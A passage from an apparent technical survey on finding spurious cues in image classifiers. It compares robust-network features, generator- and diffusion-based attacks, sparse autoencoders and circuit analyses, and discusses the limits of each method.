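*UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, explicitly separates the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the subset that a trained model exploits. Its method first searches the data for candidates, then tests causally whether the model relies on them. A robust image classifier is suited to the first step. Its tendency to rely on context may even help, because it could make a weak cue easier to notice. If the theory holds for real images, an ℓ2-trained network should be the better choice, since an ℓ∞-trained one may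 ignore cues of small scale.

Standard networks share many of the robust network's cues. The photographs in Spurious ImageNet fooled them too, though less badly, and in *Spuriosity Rankings* different networks tended to rely heavily on context for the same classes. In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that the class mattered a great deal. For ships and birds, for instance, several kinds of network were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. A list of suspicious classes from a robust network is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for faults in a standard one.

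The strength of the reliance carries over less well, partly because it depends on both the representation and the final layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a standard ResNet-50 scored 92 per cent on ImageNet-9 objects without a background and 86 per cent on objects with a random one. Its representation evidently contained what it needed to recognize the objects, but the background still interfered. Refitting only the final layer on images with random backgrounds significantly improved the random-background score. Two networks can therefore both have a feature for bird feeders but give it very different weights. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* reports that the training method substantially changes how much vision transformers rely on spurious cues, even when the architecture is the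 same.

Treating a robust neural feature as a general detector is also risky. Moayeri and colleagues could check this on RIVAL10 because workers had marked where each attribute appeared. Within the class "dog", they found a neural feature of a robust ResNet-50 whose saliency maps matched the outlines of floppy ears well, including on new photographs. When they repeated the search across all classes, the saliency maps still looked reasonable, but the features' activations did not separate photographs with an attribute from those without it. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* concludes that such labels can be reliable only within a class. Salient ImageNet mostly uses them that way, but a search for a cue across a whole photo collection goes beyond a single class.

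Each candidate cue therefore needs a test on the inspected network itself. One can disturb the cue in photographs that contain the object, paste it into photographs of something else, or collect photographs that show it alone. None of these tests, described in earlier sections, requires the inspected network to be robust. If a robust network uses feeders as a cue for hummingbirds, and the inspected network labels empty feeders "hummingbird", that is direct evidence that the inspected network uses the cue too. If the inspected network passes these tests, the cue may still be a property of the dataset worth fixing, but it isn't a demonstrated fault of that network. Singla and colleagues gave much the same warning about Barlow's features.

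Such tests cannot reveal cues missing from the list, such as the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in standard networks. Those patterns also help reconcile the two views of spurious features. Adversarial training can reduce reliance on cues that a small change destroys, like these patterns, and increase reliance on cues that survive it, such as a stretch of water.

### Debugging without a robust network

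Several newer methods avoid the problem by working directly on the network being inspected. The plain search described earlier fails on a standard network, so these methods need another way to keep the result readable.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) attacked a network by changing the internal values of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so that each attack had to take the form of something visible. Successful attacks suggested which features the network wrongly associates with a class. The researchers tested each guess by pasting one natural image into another and checking whether the network made the predicted mistake.

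The generator reintroduces the outside prior that adversarial training had made unnecessary. The pasting test largely compensates for this, because it uses natural images and its result doesn't depend on the generator. But the test can't recover an association that the generator couldn't depict. A successful paste also shows only that someone can fool the network this way, and the combination may never occur in ordinary photographs.

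*DiG-IN* (2023) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose. The inspected network guides the diffusion model towards images that activate a chosen neuron or change the predicted class. In one standard classifier, the images showed subtle differences between four neurons that all respond to some kind of water. The method can also alter a misclassified photograph until the network classifies it correctly, which suggests what the network had been missing. DVCE, an earlier method for altering images this way, needed a robust classifier on ImageNet. In a user study, participants rated DiG-IN's images as more realistic than DVCE's and better at showing the features of the target class.

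The diffusion model is also an outside prior, so a realistic picture isn't necessarily faithful to the network being studied. Pictures from a robust network avoid this problem, but they show that network's features rather than those of the standard classifier being debugged. For debugging a standard classifier, the diffusion model's fault seems easier to manage. If a picture for a "water" neuron shows a lake with reeds, one can remove the reeds and measure the neuron's activation again.

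Language models can also supply candidate cues, as GPT-4 did for SpurLens. This method needs no optimized image, and every cue has a name from the start. But it relies on the associations the language model has learned, and GPT-4 would be unlikely to suggest cartoon frogs as a cue for a dam.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the inspected network's own activations need no image prior, because people interpret each dictionary unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined the 64 COCO photographs that most strongly activated each unit and found a unit for hands that was active when the model reported a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes with no such object in the picture. This method doesn't produce an optimized image, and the photographs don't establish that the hand unit caused the mistakes. Testing that would require switching the unit off and checking whether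 the mistakes stop.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The method represents a transformer's computation as a circuit of features. The researchers examined the circuit for a single photograph from each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, such as graffiti in the class "freight car", and found the cue's feature each time. Removing that feature reduced the network's dependence on the cue almost as much as SpuFix, the repair based on a robust network's components. Since the researchers knew which classes had faults and chose photographs that contained the cue, the test shows that the method can locate a known fault, but is weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one.

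The most recent proposal is also meant to work without a human judge. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes circuits of concepts in a standard ViT-B/16 transformer. For each pair of concepts, it compares how strongly one contributes to the other with how often the two are active in the same images. The method labels a concept that contributes strongly to a class as causal if the two are often active together and spurious if they seldom are. The published examples are again "freight car" and "hummingbird".

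This rule works for a cue such as a feeder, which is missing from most photographs of hummingbirds. But the result depends heavily on which images are counted. Players appear in most of ImageNet's photographs of ice hockey pucks, so a network that relied on the players would seem to rely on a causal feature unless the count also included photographs of pucks without players.
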